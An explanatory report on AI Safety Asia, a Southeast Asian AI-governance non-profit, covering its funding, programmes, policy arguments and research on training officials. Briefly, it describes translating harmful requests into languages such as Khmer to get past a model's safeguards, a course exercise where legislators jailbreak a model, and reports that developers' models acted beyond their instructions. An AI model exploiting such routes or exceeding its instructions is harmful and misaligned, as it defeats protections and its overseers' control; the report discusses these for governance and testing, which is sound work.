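# AI Safety Asia's case for building AI governance capacity in Asia

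## What is AI Safety Asia, and what is it trying to change?

AI Safety Asia (AISA) is a non-profit organisation that works with Asian governments on the risks of artificial intelligence. It began in 2024 and has worked mainly in Southeast Asia, where it brings officials and experts together, studies AI policy and runs training. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a joint report by AISA and the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, explains that AISA exists because the United States, China and Europe hold most of the computing power, talent and money behind AI, and so shape most of the rules. AISA wants Asian governments to have a say in those rules and to build governance capacity, meaning the knowledge, staff, institutions and working relationships needed to manage AI risks.

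### Founders, staff and money

Public documents name two co-founders, Edward Tsoi and Lyantoniette Chua. Tsoi is the chief executive. According to the World Economic Forum's *Tsoi Mang Hin*, a short biography under his Chinese name, he ran the Asia-Pacific arm of a start-up, founded a Hong Kong charity that has supported education in Myanmar since 2011, and sat on the board of Amnesty International Hong Kong. Chua, the first author of the Brookings report, was AISA's executive director for "strategic futures & global affairs" in August 2025. Supheakmungkol Sarin's title at that time was simply executive director, according to the programme for the report's launch, Brookings' *AI safety governance in Southeast Asia* (2025). Alejandro Reyes, then listed as a scholar at the Asia Society in Hong Kong, moderated the launch. By March 2026 he was AISA's chief strategy officer.

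AISA's location is less clear. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of public-interest technology projects, places it in Manila in its entry *AI Safety Asia (AISA)*, while AISA issued its March 2026 press release from Hong Kong. Its first roundtable covered Jakarta, and the next covered Manila and took place online. The team is probably spread across the region.

Public records show two sums of money for AISA. *DotAsia Foundation*, a grant record from the philanthropic organisation Luminate, lists US$110,000 for twelve months in 2025. The named recipient is the DotAsia Foundation, but the project title includes AISA, so DotAsia seems to have taken the money on AISA's behalf. In early 2026, AISA sought at least $60,000, and ideally $100,000, through *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a proposal on Manifund, a website where donors pick charitable projects to fund. The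 smaller budget set aside $30,000 for staff and contractors, $27,500 for activities and $2,500 for overheads. JueYan Zhang offered the full $100,000 through AISTOF, a fund for AI safety work. Neither record gives AISA's total income, and there may well be other donors. If these two sums make up most of its income, AISA is small for its very large remit.

### Convening, research and capacity-building

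AISA sorts its work into three programmes, which overlap a good deal in practice.

AISA began by convening people. Between September 2024 and March 2025 it held six roundtables with more than 30 panellists and over 1,000 participants, including people from all eleven Southeast Asian countries. A Philippine government research institute and WhiteBox Research, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers, supported the Manila event. AISA has since moved towards smaller meetings with more senior participants. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, it co-hosted a session on what it calls AI crisis diplomacy, which means preparing governments to coordinate across borders when an AI-related incident occurs. Its partners for the session were the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The next day it co-hosted a reception for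 the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

AISA's research programme is called the Policy Lab. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Policy Lab*, the Lab's standing product is the SEA Observatory, an online overview of AI policy in Southeast Asia. The Brookings report is AISA's longest piece of research so far. It shows how the programmes support one another, since Chua and colleagues drew much of their material from the six roundtables and the rest from documents. They acknowledge that their country profiles therefore lean towards what the invited panellists thought important.

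AISA builds capacity through teaching and rehearsal. It has a Governance Academy, and the Belarusian website ICTT reported that it launched a ten-week course with the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025) outlines another project, which models disruptions such as an AI arms race, mass job automation or an accident with a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend). Leaders then work through the scenarios in workshops and write "Preparedness Playbooks" for them.

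AI Safety Asia (2026) reports that its three programmes have together "engaged" more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries. "Engaged" could mean anything from taking a ten-week course to attending a ninety-minute online event.

### What AISA means by safety

Technical researchers often use "AI safety" to mean keeping very capable AI systems under control. AISA uses the term much more broadly. Chua and colleagues call it "nebulous" and define it as designing, deploying, governing and using AI in ways that prevent unintended harm, which includes fairness, transparency and accountability. AI security is narrower and means protecting AI systems from outside threats such as cyberattacks or deliberate manipulation. For their own purposes, they adopt a practical reading of safety that centres on "institutional readiness, risk management, and developmental goals". On that reading,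 a ministry that learns to carry out its own AI guidelines has made the country safer, even if nobody there works on controlling advanced models. Policies that treat AI mainly as an economic matter, such as subsidies to attract developers, do not count as safety governance.

Frontier AI means general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable models of the day. Chua and colleagues take the idea from the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023. They note that the systems that qualify change over time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 arguably qualified on release in 2022 but was commonplace three years later.

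They also divide risks into catastrophic and societal. Catastrophic risks are unlikely but would have a very high impact, such as human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation after people lose control of an AI system. Societal risks are more likely and less extreme, and include job losses, misinformation and tension between communities. Most of the risks Southeast Asian governments already worry about, from deepfakes to cybercrime, are societal.

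The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is the region's main intergovernmental body and makes decisions by consensus. It had ten members when the Brookings report appeared, and Timor-Leste became the eleventh in October 2025. AISA prefers the term "Global Majority" for the countries that others call developing or the Global South, because most of the world's people live in them.

### From a training course to lower risk

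A theory of change explains how an organisation's activities are supposed to lead, step by step, to the result it wants. Charities and their funders use theories of change to expose the assumptions in a plan. For example, if a course is meant to lower a risk, someone should be able to explain how it would do so. AISA's report with Brookings, its funding proposal, its press material and its project pages contain the pieces of a theory of change but don't put them in order. Arranged in order, the pieces form a chain of five steps.

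1. Officials gain knowledge and contacts. AISA states this directly. Its March 2026 release describes the work as strengthening the "knowledge, networks, and trust" that governing AI requires.
2. Governments adopt basic safeguards. AISA states the goal: Chua and colleagues urge national governments to implement policy better, collect better data, address frontier risks and streamline their institutions. That trained and well-connected officials will bring this about is an inference.
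3. The region aligns its rules and positions. This too is a stated goal, in the form of harmonised approaches without identical regulation. The idea that it grows out of step 2 is an inference.
4. Asian governments influence global rules and respond together to incidents. AISA states both aims, and for incidents it also explains the mechanism.
5. Risks fall. AISA states this as a belief. Its entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide holds that well-governed AI in Asia will mitigate catastrophic risks and reduce harm to society. How Asian influence would change the behaviour of the companies that build frontier models, most of them American or Chinese, is left for the reader to infer.

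The link between the second and third steps looks weaker than it appears in the list. Chua and colleagues report that Southeast Asian governments readily adopt voluntary guidelines but hesitate over binding law, and they warn that the resulting mixture could complicate harmonisation. Thailand and Vietnam had drafted laws that borrow the European Union's practice of regulating AI by level of risk, while several neighbours had no national AI strategy. If each government writes its own rules first, success at step 2 could make step 3 harder, and a few incompatible laws may be enough to stall agreement in a body that works by consensus. Regional texts can also come before national ones, as in Brunei, whose planned guidelines draw on ASEAN documents.

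Countries may be able to respond jointly to incidents without step 3. AISA's example is a system that operates in one country, runs on computers in another and affects a third. AISA argues that regulators who have tested AI models together come to trust each other, so in a crisis they can call each other, compare what they are seeing and check claims before anyone retaliates. It cites cooperation on pandemics and cybersecurity as evidence that governments can already do this, but says that channels between technical evaluators are missing. Those channels depend far more on contacts (step 1) than on matching legislation. AISA could therefore make a cross-border deepfake scandal less dangerous even if it fails to bring ASEAN's rules closer together. Influencing global rules is harder, because governments need a common position before they can bargain as a group.

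AISA measures its success by early results. For the India summit, the AI Safety Asia proposal promised a short memo to participants within ten working days and follow-up calls with interested governments. AISA would count the project a success if three or four concrete proposals were being designed with governments or institutions and at least one had the backing of a senior decision-maker. These are reasonable, checkable goals for $100,000. Meeting them would show that discussions had led to plans, but not whether those plans had made anyone safer, which no organisation of this size could easily determine.

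### Has the mission changed?

AISA has described its purpose in several ways in less than two years. The earliest dated description is in DOST-ASTI's *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents Virtual Roundtable on Asia's Perspective* (2024), the Philippine institute's notice for the Manila roundtable that October. It describes AISA as "dedicated to reducing catastrophic AI risks". The Civic Tech Field Guide entry also mentions catastrophic risk, but adds harm to society and the hope of fairer economic development for "60% of the global population", roughly Asia's share. The directory last modified that entry in March 2026, but the text is probably early because it shares so much with the 2024 notice (local talent, policy research, intergenerational dialogue, a gap between North and South).

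By August 2025 the emphasis had changed. The note about AISA in the Brookings report describes its goal as building Asia into a "globally-leading safe and responsible AI innovator" and helping societies adopt AI safely. The Manifund proposal uses almost the same words. In March 2026 AISA used the phrase "durable governance infrastructure", by which it means regionally grounded research, structured peer learning and engagement aimed at implementation. None of these three self-descriptions mentions catastrophe.

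Most of this looks like a change of wording. In 2025, the year of the Brookings report, AISA told the Paris Peace Forum that it was "urgently building Asia's AI Safety ecosystem" to mitigate catastrophic outcomes, so its wording seems to depend on the audience at least as much as on the date. The Brookings report also recommends that ASEAN cooperate on catastrophic risk. The Manifund page is labelled "Global catastrophic risks", although the incidents it describes are fraud, cyber operations and disrupted infrastructure. The scope was broad from the start, as the 2024 roundtable's title was a question about whether AI safety concerns "X Risks" (existential risks) or a "Spectrum of Risks".

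AISA's intended audience has changed more clearly. The DOST-ASTI notice describes AISA as a body that would develop a new generation of AI safety talent through dialogues and scholar programmes. By 2026 it was seeking ministers, regulators and the heads of government testing teams. A scholar may need ten years to reach an influential post, whereas AISA hoped to schedule calls with governments within two weeks of the India session.

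The newer language also leaves open whether safety or adoption comes first. AISA treats the two as compatible, and experts on its panels in Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia told it that safety rules are increasingly seen as a precondition for responsible development. Yet Chua and colleagues also find that governments in the region tend to give safety lower priority when they are short of staff and want growth. An official can commit to "safe and responsible" leadership without ranking the two. That makes the phrase easier to accept than a warning about catastrophe, but it also gives AISA less to hold the official to.

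## Why does AISA say Asian governments matter, and what separates them from the Western-led debate?

AISA made its fullest case for Asian governments in the August 2025 report with Brookings. It argues that the United States, China and Europe are now setting the global rules on AI, and that Southeast Asia's 700 million people will live with the effects while their governments are largely absent from the discussions. Chua and colleagues quote the maxim that anyone missing from the table is on the menu. They also argue that if these governments took part, the rules would suit more of the world, and the region could connect AI safety bodies in rival countries that rarely deal with one another.

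Chua and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from AISA's six roundtables. AISA invited at least one AI governance expert to speak for each country. Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore had a session each, while the other eight countries shared three. The report gives the number of panellists as "over 30" in the main text and 29 in the appendix on method, but its list of speakers has 25 names, five of them advisers to AISA. Speakers also reviewed the profiles of the countries they had discussed. Chua and colleagues suspect that having officials on the panels steered the discussion towards government policy. The panels did not directly discuss the report's recommendations, which are the authors' own. The roundtables are therefore decent evidence of how a small, well-placed group sees policy in each country, but not of whether governments want what the report recommends.

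### Rules, people and exposure

The first premise holds up only in part. AI development is certainly concentrated. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. But the rules look less settled than Chua and colleagues feared when they warned that approaches were hardening. In 2026 the European Union postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, and a US executive order set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization. Asian governments therefore have more time to influence the rules than the report implied, but they also need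 staff for more venues.

The second premise is Southeast Asia's exposure to AI. Internet use there doubled in a decade to over 73% of people in 2024, and forecasts put the region's digital economy at almost $1 trillion by 2030. That is a good reason for the region to want a say in how AI is governed, though it doesn't give Washington or Beijing any particular reason to grant one.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) offer such a reason in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, arguing that harm that starts in the region spreads beyond it. Criminal groups run large scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. By one UN estimate, hundreds of thousands of people work in them, many trafficked, and Americans alone lost an estimated $3.5 billion to these groups in 2023. AI lets a scammer clone voices and hold several conversations at once. American and European governments therefore have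 a self-interested reason to learn what Southeast Asian police and regulators know. The article isn't wholly independent support for AISA, since Kraprayoon spoke at AISA's roundtable on Malaysia and Thailand.

### How absent are they?

Chua and colleagues track which of the region's eleven countries took part in the AI summits in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024) and Paris (2025), and in the main international committee on AI standards. Singapore chaired a session at the British summit, while Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Thailand and Vietnam did not attend. Attendance had improved by Paris, where six countries took part: Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam, Cambodia and Timor-Leste. Brunei missed all three summits. Chua and colleagues admit that four forums are a rough measure, and they don't read absence as indifference. Several officials told the roundtables that representation mattered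 to them, and the likelier causes of absence are small administrations and more pressing work at home.

The word "absent" fits Asian governments less well in 2026. In July, all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner and colleagues report that several participants in a later expert discussion saw it as the first real chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance, though others found the Geneva talks abstract. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has held a roundtable in Tokyo and a workshop in Bangkok with Southeast Asian governments. AISA's own pitch to donors for the India summit relied on the fact that senior Asian officials would "already be present".

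According to *A dynamic dialogue with Southeast Asia*, the OECD meetings aimed to turn international guidance into local practice, so the participants were adapting principles that others had largely written. The Tech for Good Institute, a regional research institute, makes a similar complaint in *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia*, describing global discussion of AI safety as more often than not "the domain of Global North countries".

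A September 2026 declaration shows how few governments in the region sign such texts. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks for mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission backed it at launch, and Singapore was the only ASEAN member among them. Signatures are also a crude measure, because a government may agree with a text but decline to sign so as not to annoy a larger power. Even so, AISA would do better to argue that the region's governments lack influence than that they lack seats.

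### Which Asia?

The name "AI Safety Asia" covers a much larger region than the evidence does. Arguments about small, under-represented states fit Laos well, but they don't apply to China, which AISA says is one of the three powers that dominate the rules. Japan and South Korea are rich countries that pay for AI training in Southeast Asia, and India hosted the 2026 summit. In the Brookings report, China, Japan, South Korea and India all appear as outside partners of ASEAN. AISA's entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide narrows the scope with the phrase "starting in Southeast Asia", but it also mentions benefits for 60% of the world's population, and only about a seventh of those people live in Southeast Asia.

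Singapore is far ahead of most of its neighbours in AI governance, which is a problem for the argument even within Southeast Asia. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 index of responsible AI that ranks Singapore eleventh in the world, with Laos and Myanmar in the bottom 15%. AISA's policy database held at least 45 AI-related documents for Singapore since 2020, against 23 for the Philippines and 12 for Malaysia, although those counts include regional texts and policies unrelated to safety. Singapore also leads ASEAN's working group on AI, and in November 2024 it joined the United States and Britain in the first international pilot for jointly testing AI models. Many of the report's examples of what the region can offer, such as open-source testing tools and a language model trained on regional languages, are Singaporean. They show what a rich city-state with a capable civil service can do, which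 Cambodia, for example, is unlikely to match soon.

This matters most for the claim that ASEAN could link rival bodies. Chua and colleagues suggest it could sign agreements with three that have limited contact with one another: the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, India's safety institute, and the China AI Safety and Development Association. ASEAN has working relations with all the powers involved, but a technical go-between needs people who can run safety tests and interpret the results, and at present those people are mostly in Singapore. The United States and China have also tentatively begun to set up their own dialogue on AI safety. If they succeed, they'll have less need for an intermediary, although smaller countries would still want to know what the two had agreed.

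### What can a country do if it builds no frontier models?

Chua and colleagues concede that Southeast Asian countries may be "price takers" in AI, with limited ability to control how frontier systems develop. The term comes from economics, where it means a buyer or seller too small to move the market price. This is a large concession because AISA argues that building governance capacity will ultimately lower risk, and catastrophic risk depends heavily on what a few American and Chinese companies do. Thailand cannot halt a training run in California, and a company that dislikes one small country's rules can choose not to offer its products there.

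Chua and colleagues reply that the region can contribute through its rules on deployment. A health ministry can protect its patients by refusing a diagnostic tool that fails its tests, wherever the developer is based. But the developer will change the product for everyone only if the market is large enough to justify the work, which means several governments must set the same requirements. Most of the region's AI rules are voluntary, so companies lose little by ignoring them. Malaysia may have more leverage, because its southern city of Johor Bahru could become one of Asia's largest data-centre hubs, and a host government can attach conditions to the computing it hosts. The report describes those data centres as an infrastructure advantage but doesn't discuss such conditions, perhaps because Malaysia wants the investment.

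Language gives the region another kind of influence. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that prompts in less common languages can get past a model's normal safeguards. Someone who speaks no Khmer could use a translation tool to put a harmful request into Khmer, then translate the model's answer back. Developers therefore need good tests in Southeast Asian languages for their own sake, and some of the work already exists, such as Typhoon2-Safety, a filter for text generated in Thai. Ee and Kraprayoon present no experiment showing the weakness, but the mechanism is plausible and easy to check.

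This argument supports involving Southeast Asian researchers more than it supports involving Southeast Asian governments, because a company can hire Khmer speakers without asking a ministry. Governments have more to offer on organised crime, where police hold case files and know how the scam centres recruit, move money and adapt. Ee and Kraprayoon want safety tests to reflect those methods, which testers in London or San Francisco would struggle to reconstruct alone.

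Singapore's diplomacy in late 2026 is the best evidence that a country without frontier models can propose ideas for governing AI. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a broad treaty that establishes principles and institutions on which later action can build, as the UN's climate convention did (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Balakrishnan also suggested an international body that would do for AI some of what existing agencies do for telecommunications and nuclear technology. He called for rigorous testing before deployment and for all states to have a meaningful stake, including those without the most advanced models. He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers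 and the money involved.

A month later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made a smaller and more practical proposal to a virtual meeting of the declaration's signatories, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He wanted countries to learn from AI near misses as well as serious failures, as airlines and regulators do in aviation. Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. They would consider a wider framework only after seeing what worked.

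Wong's reasoning answers the price-taker objection better than anything in the Brookings report. Public knowledge of the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, but the businesses and governments that use those models also run into serious failures. Many of these failures cause no harm and don't have to be reported. A country that uses AI heavily can therefore hold useful safety information even if it doesn't build AI. But users see only what happens after release. The July 2026 disclosures that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had acted on their own, for example, came from the companies.

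Both ideas are still proposals. They also do not show that AISA's approach works, because Singapore was producing AI policy years before AISA existed. They are encouraging for the other ten countries mainly because joining a reporting scheme takes few resources.

### Development first

AISA first attributes the gap to a shortage of money and staff. Chua and colleagues note that Britain planned to spend £100 million on AI safety research by 2030 and that Singapore's safety institute received $37 million. Most of the region can't spend nearly that much. Low wages make it hard for the Philippines to keep AI specialists. Myanmar is in a civil war, and Timor-Leste is still building basic services. In Indonesia and Thailand, several agencies have overlapping responsibilities for AI, so even the available staff may duplicate one another's work.

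Governments also want different things from AI. Malaysia hopes it will help the country reach high-income status, the Philippines worries about jobs in its large outsourcing industry, and Vietnam concentrates on data protection and cybersecurity. Governments usually make AI policy as part of a plan for the digital economy. The economic gains look fairly certain, while the science of AI safety looks unsettled. By mid-2025, only Singapore and Thailand had procedures for managing the risks of generative AI, and ASEAN had not yet addressed agents, which act with little supervision, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal or surpass people across a wide range of tasks.

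Governments outside Asia share some of these priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that in more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. This may largely reflect the views of developing countries, which make up most of the UN, but it also suggests that part of the divide is between governments and the people who lobby them. The Trump administration also puts adoption first. Southeast Asian governments differ in that most have few specialists available to work on safety once they have dealt with growth.

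Finally, AISA says that people in the region care more about societal risks than catastrophic ones. It asked all panellists and listeners at its roundtables how they would ideally divide government resources between existential and societal risks. Close to 70% favoured a focus on societal risks. The participants included students, researchers, people from industry and government staff from across the region.

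The figure comes from people who chose to attend an AI safety event, and Chua and colleagues do not say how many of the 1,000 or more participants answered. They use it to support a point about governments, although officials were only part of the audience. The series title also set "X Risks" against a "Spectrum of Risks", which invited people to treat the two as rivals. On the other hand, this audience has probably heard more about existential risk than most people, so the wider public might lean even further towards societal risks. And because the question was about dividing resources, someone in the 70% could still want a fair amount spent on preventing catastrophe.

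### Can catastrophic risk wait?

Given these constraints, Chua and colleagues prioritize the work using an Eisenhower matrix, a planning tool that sorts tasks by urgency and importance.

| Urgency | Importance | Focus areas for Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | A baseline of AI safety governance in every country; frontier AI preparedness; regional talent; compatible national rules; international representation |
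| High | Moderate | Research and development on AI safety |
| Moderate | High | Strategies for managing catastrophic risk |

They acknowledge that a UN expert panel on AGI called catastrophic risk very urgent for the world. But they argue that "strategic sequencing is paramount" for Southeast Asia, and that countries must build foundations before they can manage later dangers. Nobody has a settled strategy for catastrophic risk, so a small ministry would have little to copy.

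The report proposes that ASEAN take on the problem in the meantime through a Southeast Asia Frontier AI and Emergency Risk Special Taskforce, or SAFER. The name uses "emergency" in place of "catastrophic" to fit the acronym. The taskforce would monitor progress towards AGI, run scenario exercises, help members agree on diplomatic positions and pool technical experts who could represent the region in standards bodies. Its plan would run from 2025 to 2028, with money from existing Japanese and European funds. After a review, it would close or merge into ASEAN's AI working group unless members renewed it by consensus.

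Pooling the work makes sense for countries that could each spare perhaps one official. The ordering is harder to defend, partly because frontier preparedness and catastrophic risk overlap so much. Chua and colleagues suggest "red lines" for developing and deploying AGI in their urgent baseline, an idea they took from the UN panel, which wanted red lines to prevent uncontrollable systems. They also list loss of control as one route to catastrophe, so the baseline already includes a measure against catastrophic risk.

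The pace of AI is the bigger difficulty. The UN scientific panel found that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. If that pace continued for the three years of the SAFER plan, capacity would grow by a factor of about 35 to 500. These figures are not a forecast, but AI systems will be very different by the end of a national plan written in 2025 and running to 2030. In February 2025, Ee and Kraprayoon called agents "fortunately mediocre" at running scams unaided. Seventeen months later, two leading developers disclosed that their models had gone beyond their instructions.

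ASEAN moves slowly. Chua and colleagues report that uneven readiness among members had already delayed talks on a regional digital economy agreement, and a new taskforce would need consensus from the same members. They suggest using "ASEAN Minus X", which lets willing countries go ahead and the rest join later. ASEAN uses it for economic agreements, so members would have to accept it for AI safety. The taskforce would also draw its experts from the national governments it was meant to relieve, and Singapore would probably supply many of them.

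Much of the foundational work would also help in a catastrophe, because a country with competent cybersecurity staff and a working data law will cope better with almost any AI emergency. Chua and colleagues also acknowledge that priorities can change and depend on one another, which leaves room to revise the matrix.

AISA's own projects don't strictly follow this order. The scenario project it described to the Paris Peace Forum already covers misaligned AI. In its March 2026 release, AISA warned that the next AI-driven crisis "will move at machine speed" and that institutions and channels for verification must exist beforehand. Singapore's focus has also shifted. In a September speech, Balakrishnan listed loss of control as one of three main dangers, alongside weapons of mass destruction and social disruption.

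"Foundations first" is poor advice for the region as a whole, though it is reasonable for a ministry in Vientiane deciding how to use its next two hires. A few officials who follow frontier developments and know whom to call in Singapore, Washington and Beijing would cost far less than bringing eleven countries up to a common baseline, and they could start before that baseline exists.

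## How are training and dialogue meant to work, and is there evidence that they do?

AISA tries to change what governments do in three ways. It trains officials so that they write and enforce better rules. It publishes an overview of the region's AI policies so that governments can compare them. It also introduces officials and experts to one another so that they can check a report quickly in a crisis. Large randomised trials of training for officials have had encouraging results, though they did not measure whether officials wrote better AI rules. There is less evidence for the other two methods.

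### Training officials

Chua and colleagues include training in their proposal for a minimum standard of AI safety governance across Southeast Asia. ASEAN's working group on AI would define the standard, which could include a national AI strategy, a comprehensive set of voluntary rules and some policy on frontier systems. ASEAN would then help the weaker countries meet it with template policies and training modules for civil servants. They count training among the "low-hanging fruit" for governments with little money, because officials can attend existing courses, such as Singapore's on digital governance and AI. They would also add frontier risks to governments' own digital-policy courses.

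A country could meet this standard with documents alone. By mid-2025, six ASEAN members had national strategies and had adopted comprehensive voluntary rules or were close to doing so. Yet Chua and colleagues warn that some policies, such as Thailand's, are too general to put into practice. A small ministry could copy ASEAN's template in a few weeks and still have nobody who can apply it. The training modules therefore matter more than the documents, but the report describes them only in outline.

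AISA's session for parliamentarians and their staff takes one morning, with a little over three hours of teaching and group work. Participants learn why AI has advanced so fast, pick up the vocabulary of large language models, and compare foreign and regional rules with their own country's. They also "jailbreak" a model, which means getting it past its safeguards. This is probably the most useful part, because a legislator who has broken a safeguard will be harder to reassure with a company's promises. A morning is too short to learn how to draft a law, so AISA's ten-week course looks like a better fit for the staff who do the drafting.

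### What trials of training have found

The most relevant experiments come from Pakistan. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) studied "deputy ministers", career officials at the start of their service. About 200 of the 15,000 people who sit the entrance exam each year get in. A lottery assigned each official either a textbook on telling cause from correlation or a self-help book. Both groups then watched lectures by their book's author, wrote two graded essays and discussed the material in a workshop. The course counted for 5% of the graduation requirements at their training academy, so they had a reason to take it seriously.

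The researchers then asked the officials to choose between a deworming programme and computer labs for schools, a decision Pakistani officials faced at the time. Each official read a summary of a randomised trial that had found long-run benefits from deworming, and chose again. Among those with econometrics training, the share who picked deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The comparison group did not move towards the evidence in the same way, and some of its members moved away from it. Trained officials were also willing to spend 300% more public money on randomised trials, and the change in their attitudes lasted at least six months. A later version of the work, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Chen and Naseer, 2023), adds that the funding they recommended for policies with trial evidence tripled.

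So a serious course can change how officials treat evidence, at least for half a year. But the Pakistani officials had good evidence to respond to. Even if AISA's course makes officials eager to follow the evidence, they may find very little, because no equivalent trial shows which licensing rule or testing requirement makes AI safer.

A second Pakistani experiment is closer to AISA's subject. In *AI Education as State Capacity*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) randomly assigned elite officials to workshops on AI. Those who attended became more willing to adopt AI and put more money into digitisation, and citizens rated their efforts more highly, especially on land disputes. The researchers also randomly assigned officials to "AI fairness activism", which lowered all three measures. The experiment seems to have grown out of *Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), a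 registered plan for 300 officials in which one group would learn about AI's benefits, another would learn about its dangers, and a third would get no training.

Officials do respond to what they hear about AI, and the content of a course matters a great deal. But adoption, spending and public ratings don't measure whether officials wrote better rules. A course that dwells on dangers might only keep AI out of government offices, without affecting the models that scammers use. AISA teaches benefits and dangers together, so its courses may influence officials less in either direction.

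Training seems to work better when it is tied to a particular task. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) studied 1,559 Pakistani judges. Some received an AI assistant built for the country's trial courts and training on how to use it, others received the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the rest received only the general training. Judges trained to use the assistant were more likely to adopt it. By analogy, AISA might get more from teaching regulators to fill in an incident report or run a standard safety test than from giving them another overview of AI governance.

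Elected politicians respond to information too. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. They told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters, which is a large effect for so little effort. However, a reminder letter is cheap and proven, and a mayor can order one alone. A binding AI law needs several ministries, a parliament and some cooperation from foreign companies, so AISA should expect a much smaller effect there.

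### Comparing policies

Chua and colleagues argue that governments need shared, up-to-date information about one another's rules before they can make them compatible, and they present AISA's SEA AI Policy Observatory as the source. ASEAN could use that information to write a "playbook" stating which national safety standards count as equivalent, so that a company that meets one country's standard would not have to start again in the next. The Observatory could also save small ministries a lot of drafting. For example, an official in Laos could adapt a Thai or Vietnamese text, much as Brunei has drawn on ASEAN's.

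Officials need to know how a neighbour's policies work in practice as well as what it has published. A count of 18 policy documents for Indonesia and 16 for Vietnam doesn't show whether anyone enforces them. Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian mayors would pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and valued larger studies more, which suggests there is demand for information about what works. The Observatory would be more useful if it also recorded how many staff work on each policy, whether a regulator has ever used it and what happened next. This information is much harder to collect than documents, and governments may not want to share it.

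### The India summit session

AI Safety Asia's (AISA's) case for dialogue depends on trust between people who evaluate AI systems. Its most ambitious attempt to turn that idea into working arrangements was the session on AI crisis diplomacy at the India summit in February 2026. AISA requested $60,000 for a 55-minute session at ministerial level, two or three private follow-up calls and a confidential memo of two to four pages. Participants could register interest in a call at the end of the session. AISA's test was whether the project produced three or four proposals, at least one with senior backing. If it did, AISA would coordinate the work itself or hand it to someone better placed.

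The speakers were well informed but less senior than AISA had hoped. The registration form, AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Diplomacy*, lists six, none as a serving minister. They included Denmark's tech ambassador, the founding chair of Tajikistan's AI council and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. AISA's later account leaves out the Danish ambassador, who may not have taken part. Ministers could have been in the audience, since the session was closed to the public. A bigger problem is that the only speaker from a Southeast Asian government was Wan Sie Lee of the media and technology regulator in Singapore, whose government needs AISA's help least in the region.

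Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, made the most concrete proposal on public record, a regional AI crisis liaison network that Tang described as "a technical hotline for the algorithmic age". It would build on two existing cybersecurity networks, FIRST, which connects incident response teams around the world, and APCERT, which does so in the Asia-Pacific. These networks could handle AI incidents themselves, bring in AI experts or work with separate AI contacts in each country. Tang argued that such a network needs technical trust but not political alignment. That would suit Taiwan, which no Southeast Asian government formally recognises, but it would also help any two governments on bad terms.

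Tang also recommended Taiwan's 111 number, a short code reserved for official text messages. Recipients know that a message from 111 is real, which makes it harder for scammers to impersonate the government. The number is the example in the speech closest to the Brazilian reminder letters, because it is simple and other governments could copy it without waiting for a regional agreement.

The March press release from AI Safety Asia (AISA) names no proposal that came out of the session and no official who backed one, but AISA published it 13 days after the event, which was early to expect results. The memo was never meant to be public. AISA may have met its test in private, but no later public account reports this. AISA could settle the question by naming one proposal and the official who backed it.

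Prime Minister Wong of Singapore has since proposed an incident-reporting pilot close to what AISA wanted, AsiaOne reported in October. Wan Sie Lee's part in the India session may connect the two, but no public evidence shows that the session influenced Wong. Others were promoting the same idea. At another session at the India summit, recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, panellists discussed an international incident-response centre. Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, described a common framework for reporting incidents, and Russell also spoke. If the pilot goes ahead, it will be very hard to say how much any one meeting contributed.

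### Rehearsing a crisis

AISA also wants officials to practise, for example through the RAISE SEA workshops and playbooks it described to the Paris Peace Forum. In July 2026, AISA and Chatham House, a London policy institute, held a tabletop exercise in Geneva on regional diplomacy after an AI incident. Participants in such exercises talk through a fictional crisis to find gaps in their response. The exercise's findings do not appear to be public.

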